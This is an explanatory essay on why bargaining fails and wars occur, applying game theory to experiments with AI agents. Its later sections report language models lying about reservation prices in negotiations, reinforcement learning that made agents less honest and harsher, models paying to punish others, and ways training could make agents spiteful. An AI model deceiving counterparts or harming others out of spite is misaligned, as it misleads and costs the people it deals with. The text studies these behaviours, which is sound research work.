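An experimenter can test for mutual optimism by privately asking each agent, before they bargain, how likely it is to win a fight. If the two probabilities add up to more than one, and the excess is larger than the share of the stakes that fighting would waste, no deal will seem better than fighting to both agents. The experimenter has to include encounters that end peacefully. Agents with favorable private information are more likely to hold out, so even rational agents will look overconfident on average if the experimenter counts only those that fought.

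The test is more precise with two copies of one model. Suppose both receive the same description of a dispute and differ only in that one plays A and the other plays B. They have the same training and no private information, so they should give the same probability that A wins. If the copy playing A gives 60 percent and the copy playing B gives 35 percent, the second copy gives its own side 65 percent, and the two sides' estimates of winning add up to 125 percent. The difference between their estimates has to come from the assigned role or from chance.

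Repetition separates these two, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The experimenter should ask many pairs, swap the roles, and vary which side the description presents first. A third copy that plays neither side can give a neutral estimate for comparison, which shows whether A, B or both favour themselves.

Copies may also share a mistake. If both think A would win 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 50, their estimates of their own chances still add up to one, and they can agree on a deal that favours A. B loses part of the prize because of that error, but the error gives neither side a reason to fight.

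## Measuring the wish to harm

Unlike an overconfident agent, which fights because it expects to gain, a spiteful agent may fight even when it expects to lose. To tell whether spite caused bargaining to fail, an experimenter needs to know how strong the spite was and how strong it would have to be to rule out a deal.

### How spite narrows the bargaining range

Suppose each side's satisfaction is its own payoff minus s times the other side's payoff. A side with s = 0 cares only about its own payoff. A side with s = 0.5 would give up to 50 cents to make the other lose a dollar.

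In the basic model, a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, so it is worth x − s(1 − x) to A. War is worth p − cA − s(1 − p − cB) to A, because A now also counts what B would keep after a war. A therefore accepts the deal if

x ≥ p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s).

The same steps for B give

x ≤ p + (cB − s·cA)/(1 + s).

The bargaining range is the gap between these two limits, and its width is

(cA + cB)(1 − s)/(1 + s).

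The table applies this to the $100 example, where a war costs each player $20.

| s | What A can receive in a deal | Width compared with no spite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 to $70 | 100% |
| 0.2 | about $37 to $63 | 67% |
| 0.5 | about $43 to $57 | 33% |
| 1 | $50 only, which is no better than war | 0% |

Even when s is well below 1, spite can make the other causes of war worse:

- If both players put their chance of winning at 60 percent, their estimates exceed one by 0.2. Without spite, the range is 0.4 wide and a deal is possible. With s = 0.5, the range is only 0.13 wide, so no deal satisfies both.
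- In the example where striking first raises a side's odds from 0.4 to 0.6 and war costs each side 0.15, some divisions could keep the peace. None can if s is above 0.2 on both sides.
- When A made a single demand without knowing B's cost, the chance of a fight was 37.5 percent. If A alone has s = 0.5, it demands 0.70 instead of 0.65, and the chance rises to 50 percent.

Clifton makes the same point without algebra. He considers it unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful that it would lose nothing from conflict, and he worries more about weaker spite that makes the other problems worse.

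### Paying to burn other people's money

The formula suggests that we can measure s by letting an agent pay to destroy someone else's money, with no gain to itself, and varying the price. An agent with s = 0.2 should pay 10 cents to destroy a dollar but refuse to pay 30. The highest price it accepts per dollar destroyed equals s, provided it has no other reason to destroy the money.

People often have reasons for fighting other than those in rationalist explanations. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players earned money by betting, and two in each group also received larger stakes and an arbitrary gift. Everyone then had one anonymous chance to "burn" the others' money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound.

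In the main sessions, 62.5 percent of players burned money, and players lost an average of 48.7 percent of their earnings this way. Burning fell noticeably only at the highest price. Misunderstanding explains little of it, since players who had clearly understood the instructions burned money at almost the same rate.

The pattern of burning suggests envy and a sense of fairness more than spite. Most players burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of anyone else's. Those who had received no gift also cared whether the others had earned their money by betting or been given it. Players who had received gifts expected the others to burn their money anyway, and Zizzo and Oswald think this made them more willing to burn.

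A later version removed the last of these motives. In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so nobody could burn money in return. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23 percent of the others' earnings. Three in four seemed to want to reduce differences in wealth.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports similar motives. In the experiment, 491 people in Britain could pay to reduce the bonuses of workers who had completed a counting task. On average, participants destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of workers who had relied entirely on a language model, and less if the workers had used it less. A general wish to harm would not depend on how the workers had earned their money.

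### Destruction between equals

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), Abbink and Sadrieh designed a game to remove envy as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in pairs for 8 to 10 rounds, earning money by evaluating magazine advertisements. Both members of a pair had the same expected earnings. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's income at no cost to themselves.

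When the victim could see what the partner had done, students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions. In another version, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the victim usually couldn't tell whether the partner was responsible, and the rate was 39.4 percent. Students with low earnings in a round did not destroy more, which is evidence against envy.

Because destroying money was free, however, the game can't measure how strong any spite was. Even a tiny s would be enough to make someone destroy money, and someone who didn't care either way might do it too. Abbink and Sadrieh also acknowledge that students may have wanted to get ahead of their partners or expected their partners to destroy money.

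In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) gave paired players equal amounts of money and let them pay to destroy each other's. Each pair played only once. According to Jeon and Mago's (2026) review of such games, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, players paid one unit for every five they destroyed. Ten percent did so when the act was visible, and 25.8 percent did so when the money might have disappeared by chance anyway.

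If these players acted only from spite, their s was above 0.2. But spite can't explain why hiding the act increased destruction. If the money might disappear anyway, paying to destroy it does less extra harm on average, so it should appeal less to someone who wants the other to lose. Hiding the act probably removed shame or blame that had deterred people. An experimenter who tests only visible harm may therefore underestimate spite.

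### Ruling out other motives

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies in which people could reduce others' earnings without gaining money. Participants did so in about 30 percent of cases. Most of the games leave room for at least one motive other than spite, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people are spiteful.

| Other motive | Control that removes it |
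|---|---|
| Envy, or a belief that the other doesn't deserve the money | Both have the same amount and earned it in the same way |
| Retaliation | The two meet only once, and the target has done nothing |
| Fear of being harmed first | Only one of them can destroy money |
| Rivalry for rank | The target already ranks lower, so harming them can't improve the agent's position |
| Boredom | The agent has another worthwhile activity |
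| Obedience to the experimenter | The choice is part of a longer task, and the experimenter can't link it to a person |

Fear is often the main motive for doing harm. In the hidden version of Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money said they expected the other player to do the same. The rest, about 11 percent of all participants, did not. Some who said they expected harm may have been excusing what they had just done.

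Games in which only one player can attack measure the wish to harm more cleanly, because the attacker has no attack to fear. Jeon and Mago describe a 2014 experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which players could pay to disable their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings. The rate of destruction was 77.8 percent when both players could do this, but nobody did it when only one could. In a similar game in 2013, about half of the players attacked when both could, and 4 percent when only one could. In two other one-sided experiments, the rates were 11 and 15.5 percent. A minority of people may therefore harm others without fear or provocation, but the share depends heavily on the game.

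Rivalry is harder to separate from spite. Suppose someone values each dollar they have at 1 and each dollar of their lead over the other player at k. Their satisfaction is (1 + k) times their own money minus k times the other's, which is equivalent to spite with s = k/(1 + k). The two motives therefore lead to the same choices in any two-player game and have the same effect on bargaining. Someone who cares only about rank, however, has no reason to harm a person who already ranks below them. In a 2016 experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, winners of a contest nevertheless destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did.

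The evidence on boredom is clearer. A 2022 study found significantly less destruction when players had something else to do. Karakostas and colleagues add that people given only one choice may destroy money just to do something, but a study that tried to control for this still found destruction.

Obedience could raise or lower the rate of destruction. In a Namibian experiment with 480 people, the rate was lowest, at 15.8 percent, when participants had to tell the experimenter what they had done, so they don't seem to have been destroying money to please him. Direct pressure from an authority did increase destruction in the analysis by Karakostas and colleagues, but that result depends on a single study.

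### How training could produce spite

AI developers could unintentionally make an agent spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes several ways this might happen. An agent might learn spite from examples of people taking revenge. Rivals could also concede more to a spiteful agent because they believe it will accept heavy losses in a fight, much as a hawkish leader can win better terms.

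Selecting agents by relative performance is the most direct way to produce a wish to harm. Suppose training favours whichever of two agents has the larger lead, meaning its own score minus the other's. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 5 increases its lead by 4. Training therefore rewards each agent for acting as if s were 1, the level at which the bargaining range disappears.

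The pressure to harm rivals is weaker when there are more of them. If training compares an agent with the average of ten rivals, harming one of them by 5 points lowers that average by only 0.5, so it isn't worth giving up 1 point to do it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld warns that the pressure can return if only two agents have a realistic chance of winning and they recognize each other.

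Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the agents into two groups. Each agent plays only against members of the other group, and the organizers rank it only against members of its own. An agent then has no reason to care how its opponents score. But each agent faces about half as many opponents, so its score measures its ability less reliably.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their absolute scores instead. They also point out that training may fail to correct excessive punishment. If agents cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal forever, nobody carries out the threat during training, so the agents never learn that it is too harsh.

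These are arguments about incentives, not experimental results. An agent that harms rivals to win a ranked contest may stop when the ranking ends, or it may come to value harm for its own sake. Macé and colleagues say that it is very unclear how training shapes an AI system's goals if developers fail to align the system with their intentions. They also acknowledge that reducing an agent's spite could lead rivals to offer it worse deals, though they expect this effect to be small.

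### Language models that punish

Some language models will pay to impose losses on others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in several economic games, with 100 trials per model in each game. In one game, a model could pay to punish a partner who had failed to cooperate with it, and in another, someone who had failed to cooperate with a third party.

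| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished on behalf of a third party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

Punishing someone who has failed to cooperate is not evidence of a general wish to harm. The models may have been enforcing a norm, as people do when they pay to fine a cheat. GPT-4o punished far more often on a stranger's behalf than on its own, which would be odd if it were taking revenge. Karakostas and colleagues excluded similar games with people from their analysis because they could not separate antisocial motives from an attempt to encourage cooperation.

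Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as a form of spite if an agent values harming wrongdoers for its own sake. A one-off game can't show whether it does. In animal studies cited in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024), chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. The 2024 paper calls the capuchins' behaviour spite, though it also looks like envy. The equivalent test for a language model is to let it harm a partner, at a loss to itself, when the partner has cooperated and has no more than the model has.

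### Testing for unprovoked harm

An experimenter could give two agents equal credits and let only one of them act. That agent could keep its credits or pay to destroy some of the other's, at prices from 0 to 1 credit per credit destroyed. In separate trials, it could pay to increase the other's credits or pay for an action with no effect. An agent that pays for the useless action as often as for the harmful one may have misunderstood the rules, or may prefer acting to doing nothing.

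The prompt can also create the behaviour. A model told to play a ruthless trader may destroy credits because the role seems to call for it, as a person might obey an experimenter. The experimenter should repeat the test with neutral instructions. If the harm stops, the role is the likely cause. But a company that deploys the model with the ruthless instructions still has an agent that behaves spitefully, which may narrow the bargaining range.

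Models may also recognize the test. Li and Shirado did not tell models that one of their games would be repeated, partly because the models might have learned how to play it from published research. A model that recognizes a joy-of-destruction game and its purpose might refuse to destroy anything for that reason. The experimenter could hide the choice in an ordinary job, such as allocating computing time, and change the usual names and numbers. The harm must still bring the agent no practical benefit, since an agent might delete a rival's files just to free up space.

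After measuring s, the experimenter can use the formula to calculate how much spite could explain. If neither agent will pay 20 cents to destroy a dollar, s is below 0.2 for both, and more than two-thirds of the bargaining range remains. The experimenter should also measure s after one agent has made a low offer, because an agent that does no unprovoked harm may still pay to punish an unfair proposal, as many people do in the ultimatum game.

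## What past wars can show about their causes

Scholars of past wars have to infer the cause from what the two sides did, including how long they fought and how they stopped. Experimenters can let people pay to destroy each other's money, but nobody can run that test on the governments of 1914, or repeat that July with Russia's intentions publicly known.

### What a battle reveals

If hidden information caused a war, fighting should help to end it, because each side learns from battles what it would not have believed from the other's words. Suppose A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A wins each battle with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. If A loses the first battle, its estimate that B is strong rises to

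(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If A offers generous terms once it is at least two-thirds sure that B is strong, a defeat in the first battle ends the war. But if A wins that battle, its estimate of the probability that B is strong falls to 0.33, and it holds out. Losing the second battle then raises the estimate to only 0.60, so the war continues.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war as a series of such battles with offers in between. The sides fight over military objectives one at a time, and a side that loses them all loses the war. Only one side knows the odds of winning a battle. The other can learn about them from the results, which nobody can fake but which partly reflect luck. It can also learn from its opponent's offers and refusals. These may be bluffs, but they can be far more informative than a battle. If every weak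 opponent would accept a certain offer, a refusal proves that the opponent isn't weak.

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once the sides have nothing more to learn from it. They need to agree only on how likely each outcome is, not on who will win, which helps explain why most wars end in a settlement before either side collapses. A weak side can also rationally start a war that it expects to lose. If its opponent overestimates its strength, a short war followed by a settlement may bring better terms than the opponent would offer if it knew how weak the side was. An attack by the weaker side therefore does not prove that its leaders were overconfident.

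In the original version of the model, a weak opponent settles immediately, a moderately strong one after one battle and a very strong one after two. Slantchev (2006), in a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, withdrew the proof. A moderately strong opponent that makes an acceptable offer reveals that it is not very strong, so the uninformed side will insist on more. A patient opponent may therefore prefer to keep posing as very strong. In the corrected analysis, moderately strong and very strong opponents may both make offers that they know the uninformed side will refuse. Settlement no longer follows the original schedule, but the uninformed side still has more reason to hold out when its possible opponents differ more in strength.

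*The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (Filson and Werner, 2007) returns to a 2002 model in which battles use up each side's limited resources. As Slantchev describes it, war begins when the attacker underestimates the defender, who fights to show that it need not concede as much as the attacker demands. Filson and Werner solved the model only for wars of at most two battles.

### How a secret can prolong a war

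Powell objected to hidden information as an explanation for long wars because years of fighting should teach both sides what they need to know. Whether he is right depends on what information is hidden.

Hidden costs are a poor explanation for a long war. In the earlier example, A demanded 0.65 without knowing B's cost of fighting, and the more resolute versions of B refused. Suppose A can make another offer immediately. A refusal suggests that B is resolute, so A will lower its demand. An irresolute B that foresees this will refuse 0.65 too, so A soon has to settle for little more than half. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who described the same problem for a seller who cannot commit to keeping the price high. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, prove that if only costs are hidden, the war's length approaches zero as the time between offers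 does. Powell found something similar in 2004.

Hidden strength is different because it also affects what A can expect from fighting. In an example from the discussion of mutual optimism, a strong B needed 0.7 of the prize to keep the peace and a weak B needed 0.3. War was worth 0.1 to A against a strong B and 0.5 against a weak one. If A offers 0.7 and B turns out to be weak, A keeps 0.3 when it could have expected 0.5 from war. A therefore has reason to delay a generous offer. Fearon and Jin find that, with plausible parameter values in their model, wars can then last for years even with almost no delay between offers.

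The delay gets worse if nothing binds A to its offers. Suppose A offers 0.4, which only a weak B would consider. If B accepts, A knows B is weak, so it can withdraw the offer and insist on something closer to 0.3. A weak B foresees this and refuses, so only fighting can show A whether B is weak. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon describes a government that makes offers no rebel group would accept, waits to see whether the rebels survive, and then switches to an offer any group would accept.

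Suppose the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rebels are strong. Strong rebels always survive, while weak ones have a 10 percent chance of defeat each month. If the rebels are still fighting after t months, the government's estimate that they are strong is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^t).

The probability that rebels who are still fighting are strong is 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. If the government will not offer terms that satisfy strong rebels until it is 80 percent sure it faces them, it waits 22 months. By then it has defeated about 90 percent of the weak groups. Roughly 63 percent of such wars end in the rebels' military defeat, and the rest end in a sudden settlement after almost two years without a serious offer. Both sides would have settled at the start if the government had known which kind of rebels it faced.

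Fearon and Jin argue that this fits the record, because governments and rebels, like warring states, rarely bargain continuously. They often fight for long periods over incompatible aims, which change surprisingly little after battles, and then negotiate seriously at a peace conference. Slantchev, by contrast, cites a 1983 study by Paul Pillar and reports that when the sides did negotiate during the fighting, their offers depended heavily on dramatic battlefield events and moved closer together over time. Both descriptions could be accurate, because governments willing to talk during a war may differ from those that refuse.

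Battles also reveal some kinds of private information better than others. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel, 2018) considers uncertainty about how much an opponent wants to conquer. This uncertainty can prolong a war because the outcome of a battle reveals little about either side's aims. Between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States tried to negotiate a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power. The talks failed, and talking alone could not resolve the Taliban's uncertainty about American aims.

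### Wars that learning does not end

A war caused by a commitment problem should end differently, because learning does not remove the problem. If B attacks because A is about to grow stronger, the war should last until one side can't continue or the fighting has prevented the shift in power, for example by wrecking the industry behind A's growth.

Dan Reiter looked for this pattern in *How Wars End* (2009), which examines more than twenty decisions about whether and how to end a war, including some from the American Civil War, the two world wars and the Korean War. One case is Britain's refusal to seek terms after France fell in 1940. If British leaders had been fighting only to learn the balance of power, that defeat should have made them more willing to compromise. Reiter attributes their refusal to the fear that Hitler would break any agreement.

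Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) combines statistics on wars between states over the past two centuries with nine case studies. He concludes that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly little destruction. The exceptionally destructive wars tended to be preventive ones, in which the side that feared decline held on to ambitious aims even when the fighting went badly. A commitment problem would produce this pattern, but the statistics alone cannot isolate its effect. Rapid shifts in power may also make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength, and that uncertainty can prolong a war too.

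In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke raises a puzzle about why preventive wars ever end. If B's attack cripples A, B becomes the stronger side, and A has no reason to trust B's promises in a settlement. If they could settle anyway, and had foreseen the terms, they should have agreed to them before fighting. Gartzke concludes that a commitment problem with no solution leads to a fight to the finish, which states will usually foresee and avoid. He therefore expects preventive wars to be intense and rare.

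In models of preventive war, victory is final, so the loser can never threaten the winner again. Few real victories are final, but a war can also end a commitment problem without destroying either side, for instance by leaving one of them with a border it can defend. A negotiated peace therefore does not prove that hidden information caused the war.

A fight to the finish doesn't prove there was a commitment problem either, since most of the wars in the rebel example ended that way. Alliances can also lead to a fight to the finish. Slantchev notes that the Second World War lasted until Berlin fell partly because the Allies feared that accepting anything less than Germany's unconditional surrender might split them from the Soviet Union.

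Asking which sides cared most about the future does not help either. Patience makes preventive war more likely in Fearon's model, but in Slantchev's it also makes a side more willing to bear the losses of fighting while its opponent learns. Changes of leadership are just as ambiguous. The leaders who start a war are often not the ones who end it, especially on the losing side. New leaders may settle because they are less patient, or because they did not stand to gain personally from the war.

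Historians can learn more about a war's causes from its course than from its length. If two governments kept fighting over the same terms after one had learned the other's true strength, and the other knew this, hidden strength is a poor explanation for the fighting that followed. Historians can sometimes find in the archives when a government learned its opponent's strength, but they also have to establish what it believed about the opponent's aims.

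### Could anyone have predicted it?

Gartzke compares a war to a coin toss because rational sides use whatever they know when they bargain. If A can see that B is strong, A offers B more. Anything both sides can see therefore affects the terms of the deal rather than whether they reach one. What A doesn't know cannot affect its demand, so as far as A can tell, it is a matter of chance whether the demand is too high for B to accept. An analyst who knows no more than A cannot predict the outcome any better.

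He compares A to an archer who has already adjusted for the wind. The archer still misses sometimes, but someone with the same information can't predict whether the next arrow will land to the left or the right. Similarly, if a share price already reflects everything investors know, only news can move it.

Gartzke accepts that scholars can predict peace, because most pairs of states have nothing to fight about or no means of fighting, and a theory can identify those pairs. But he originally argued that war should occur about half the time among pairs that could fight, so each sample of wars has a "shadow sample" of about the same size, made up of cases that ended peacefully.

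The figure of one half was a mistake. Gartzke used Fearon's $100 example, with war still costing A $20 but B's cost equally likely to be anything from zero to C. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, point out that the original proof ignored A's own cost when it worked out A's best demand. With that cost included, the chance of war is (1 − 20/C)/2, as in the earlier example where A made a single demand. If C is $40, A demands $60 and B fights whenever its cost is below $10, so the chance of war is 25 percent. If A's own cost were $5, the chance would be about 44 percent. The theory therefore predicts fewer wars when war would cost A more, even if no one can say which crises will end in war.

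That prediction is hard to test. Coletta and Gartzke stress that a researcher who doesn't know the states' costs doesn't know what rate of war would confirm the model. Comparing groups of states may not help. Democracies, for example, might find war costlier and so demand less, but they might also face a different range of opponents, which would change the predicted rate as well.

The argument also depends on how little the analyst knows. A doesn't know B's cost, but B does and acts on it. An analyst who learns years later that B's cost was $5 can explain why B refused a demand of $60. Gartzke replies that such an analyst would be describing the war with information that A lacked, and that scholars are tempted to infer a state's resolve from the fact that it fought. The explanation is circular if the only evidence of B's resolve is that B went to war, but not if the evidence is a document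 that B's government wrote before the crisis.

Gartzke's argument does not apply to wars that result from commitment problems alone. If everyone knows that power is about to shift by more than any bargain can offset, then under the model the sides will fight, and an outside analyst can predict this too. How widely his argument applies therefore depends on his claim that such wars are rare. If Weisiger is right, they are also the most destructive.

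### Disputes that never happen

States that foresee a war can give way, arm themselves or avoid the dispute altogether. The historical record contains only the crises that remain after these choices, and among them a real cause of war can appear not to make fighting more likely.

Suppose 1,000 pairs of rivals face a large shift in power and another 1,000 do not. Where power is stable, a dispute leads to war 20 percent of the time. Half of the pairs facing a shift have an outsider who can guarantee a deal, and their disputes lead to war 10 percent of the time. The other half have no guarantor, and their disputes would lead to war 90 percent of the time. Whoever raises a dispute gains 1 if it ends peacefully and loses 1 if it ends in war, so rivals raise disputes only when the chance of war is below one half.

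| | Power is shifting | Power is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rivals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wars if every pair had a dispute | 500 | 200 |
| Pairs that do have a dispute | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wars that occur | 50 | 200 |
| Share of disputes that end in war | 10% | 20% |

On average, the shift in power raises the risk that a dispute would end in war from 20 to 50 percent. But a researcher who compares only the disputes that took place would conclude that it halves the risk. Gartzke sensibly recommends studying samples that include peace as well as war, but that doesn't solve this problem. Among all pairs, there are 50 wars per 1,000 where power is shifting and 200 per 1,000 where it is stable, so the shift would appear to cut the risk by three quarters.

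Every pair without a guarantor avoided disputes, so a researcher who knew which pairs had one would learn part of what happened. But the researcher still couldn't measure how dangerous disputes without a guarantor would have been, because none took place.

Selection can also make something that prevents war look dangerous. Fearon made this point in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) about studies that look only at crises, where a challenger has already made a threat. Suppose 100 states would like to seize a neighbour's province. If the neighbour has no ally, all 100 threaten it, 80 back down when it stands firm, and 20 go to war. If it has a well-known ally, those 80 never make a threat. The other 20, the most determined, still do, and half of them back down when the ally steps in. The alliance reduces wars from 20 to 10, but the share of crises that end in war rises from 20 to 50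 percent.

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a related argument about lawsuits. When a case is one-sided, both parties can usually predict the verdict, so they settle. Most trials therefore involve close cases, where small errors of judgement can lead both parties to expect victory. Priest and Klein reasoned that if both have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will win about half of these trials even when the law strongly favours one side. A change in the law might then alter the terms of thousands of settlements without changing the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

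### Logs of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents can keep records that historians of war rarely have. A log might contain each agent's instructions, including what a failed deal would cost that agent, and every offer and reply. If the instructions give B's cost as $5, an investigator can check whether B should have refused a demand for $60 without inferring B's resolve from the refusal. This avoids Gartzke's charge of circularity, provided that B acts on the number in its instructions.

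An investigator can also restart an encounter from a saved state and run it 100 times. In the simple model, a B with a given cost always gives the same answer to the same demand. If the same two agents, with the same secrets, reach a deal in 60 runs and fail to in the other 40, hidden information cannot explain why the runs differ. The difference may come from chance in how the models generate their replies. Changing one condition at a time in such replays is a separate method, closer to an experiment than to historical study.

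It may be harder to infer the cause of a conflict from its length when the agents are language models than when they are states. The convergence principle assumes that both sides learn from fighting, but in Prasad and Nguyen's debates the models became more confident of victory as they argued. Two language models could therefore keep fighting because they fail to learn, even without a commitment problem. Logging each agent's private estimates after every round would help to distinguish a failure to learn from a commitment problem. If the estimates stay incompatible, the agents have not learned, but if they converge on the truth and the agents still fight, something else is preventing a deal.

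Logs are still subject to selection. An investigator who reads only the logs of breakdowns may find secrets in every one, but agents probably keep secrets in most successful deals too. Deployed agents also choose whom to deal with and what to dispute. A purchasing agent may stop approaching suppliers that have refused it before, and an owner may switch off an agent after one expensive failure. The most dangerous pairings then disappear from the data, like the 500 pairs without a guarantor.

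A platform could reduce this problem by recording the deals that agents considered but did not pursue. It could also pair a small share of agents at random. In the example, the data would then include some pairs without a guarantor and show that 90 percent of their disputes end in a fight. The platform would be causing some of those fights, so it should limit random pairing to deals where a breakdown would do users little harm. But agents may behave differently when little is at stake, as Abbink and colleagues' players did when they had only a few cents to gain.

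## Language-model agents that bargain with private information

When two language models bargain in an experiment, the researcher sets both reservation values and can read every message, and so can check whether a model misstated its reservation value and whether the two missed a deal that would have suited both. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) did this with models haggling over groceries.

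In each negotiation, two copies of one model play a buyer and a seller of a kilogram of rice. The seller's minimum price is a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum is a random amount between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of their two prices. If they never trade, both earn nothing.

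In the four conditions, both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. The researchers tested five models, with 80 negotiations per condition. One of the five, GPT-5.2, also scored honesty from 0 to 4 in the conversations where a limit was hidden. An agent scored 0 for lying outright about its limit, 1 for misleading claims that were technically true, 2 for keeping quiet, and more for openness.

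| Model | Share won by an uninformed buyer | Share won by an uninformed seller | Honesty of the informed seller | Honesty of the informed buyer | Failed negotiations out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 | 2 |

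The shares are fractions of the surplus, the gap between the two limits. Informed agents regularly misled the other side, yet the uninformed side took more than half of the surplus in every case. When both agents knew everything, they split it almost evenly.

### Why knowing less paid

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a first offer to pull the final price towards it. In their account, the informed agent's claims are not convincing enough to move the price, but the uninformed agent's extreme opening offer can move it because it doesn't depend on anyone believing a claim.

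Suppose the rice seller would accept $1.50 and knows that the buyer would pay $2.70. The seller has no reason to ask for more than $2.70. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is above $1.20, so it can open at $1.20, which the seller would never accept. If both concede at the same rate, they meet at $1.95, and the buyer gets 62.5 percent of the surplus.

The account is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not vary the opening offers. They also write that credulous uninformed agents made concessions against their own interest, which is hard to reconcile with those agents taking the larger share.

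The claim that the result reverses game theory's prediction also needs qualification. An informed side can take most of the surplus if it can make a final demand, as A could in Fearon's model. Here both agents name a price simultaneously, even in the last round, so neither can make a final demand. The result does differ from Roth and Murnighan's result with people, where the player with the smaller prize got better terms by knowing both prizes.

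### Bluffing without breakdown

Deal rates were between 97.5 and 100 percent in every condition. Two of the 400 negotiations in which nothing was hidden failed, as did nine of the 1,200 in which something was, so hiding the limits made little difference to the failure rate.

A bluff prevents a deal only if the agent insists on a price beyond the other's limit until the last round. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 opened at $3.20. It said that an offer of $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it could not go below $2.30. These claims were false, but the buyer was willing to pay up to $2.64, and they traded at $2.30. The opening price would have prevented a deal if it had been final, but the seller had several rounds left in which to lower it.

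The design also makes agreement easy. The two ranges do not overlap, so a price of $2.10 for the rice suits every possible buyer and seller, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. Even where the theorem applies, the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains from trade, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*.

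### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They first trained only the buyer or only the seller, against an untrained partner that did not know the trained agent's limit. The table compares the untrained model with agents trained by two methods, GRPO and CISPO.

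| Trained agent | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in the agent's own earnings | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training made the agents better at bargaining and less honest, although the reward had no term for deception. It also made negotiations break down more often. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with the GRPO seller and by 28 with the CISPO seller, which raised its prices more but earned less from doing so.

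The seller knew the buyer's limit exactly, so ignorance of it cannot explain these failures. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above that limit, so the untrained buyer often accepted deals at a loss. A seller can earn more from such a buyer by asking too much, even if some negotiations fail. Getting 102 percent of the surplus in seven negotiations out of ten and nothing in the rest averages about 71 percent, which is more than getting 55 percent every time. This resembles Fearon's trade-off between risk and return, except that the seller is gambling on whether the buyer will make a mistake.

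The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. It came to favour the seller and closed fewer deals. Any deal here yields the whole surplus, so total welfare depends only on how often the agents agree. When only the buyer knew both limits, training with CISPO lowered welfare from 0.90 to 0.83 of the maximum. The paper's main text gives 0.14 as the largest loss from joint training, but in its appendix that figure is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer. When neither agent knew the other's limit, the jointly trained seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

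Deception and breakdowns therefore increased together, but the deception may not have caused the breakdowns. The trained agents' messages stayed bland while their offers became harsher. In one case, the seller proposed discussing a "mutually agreeable" deal while asking $7.00 for salt. The buyer paid $6.50, although its limit was $6.17.

### How far to trust the honesty scores

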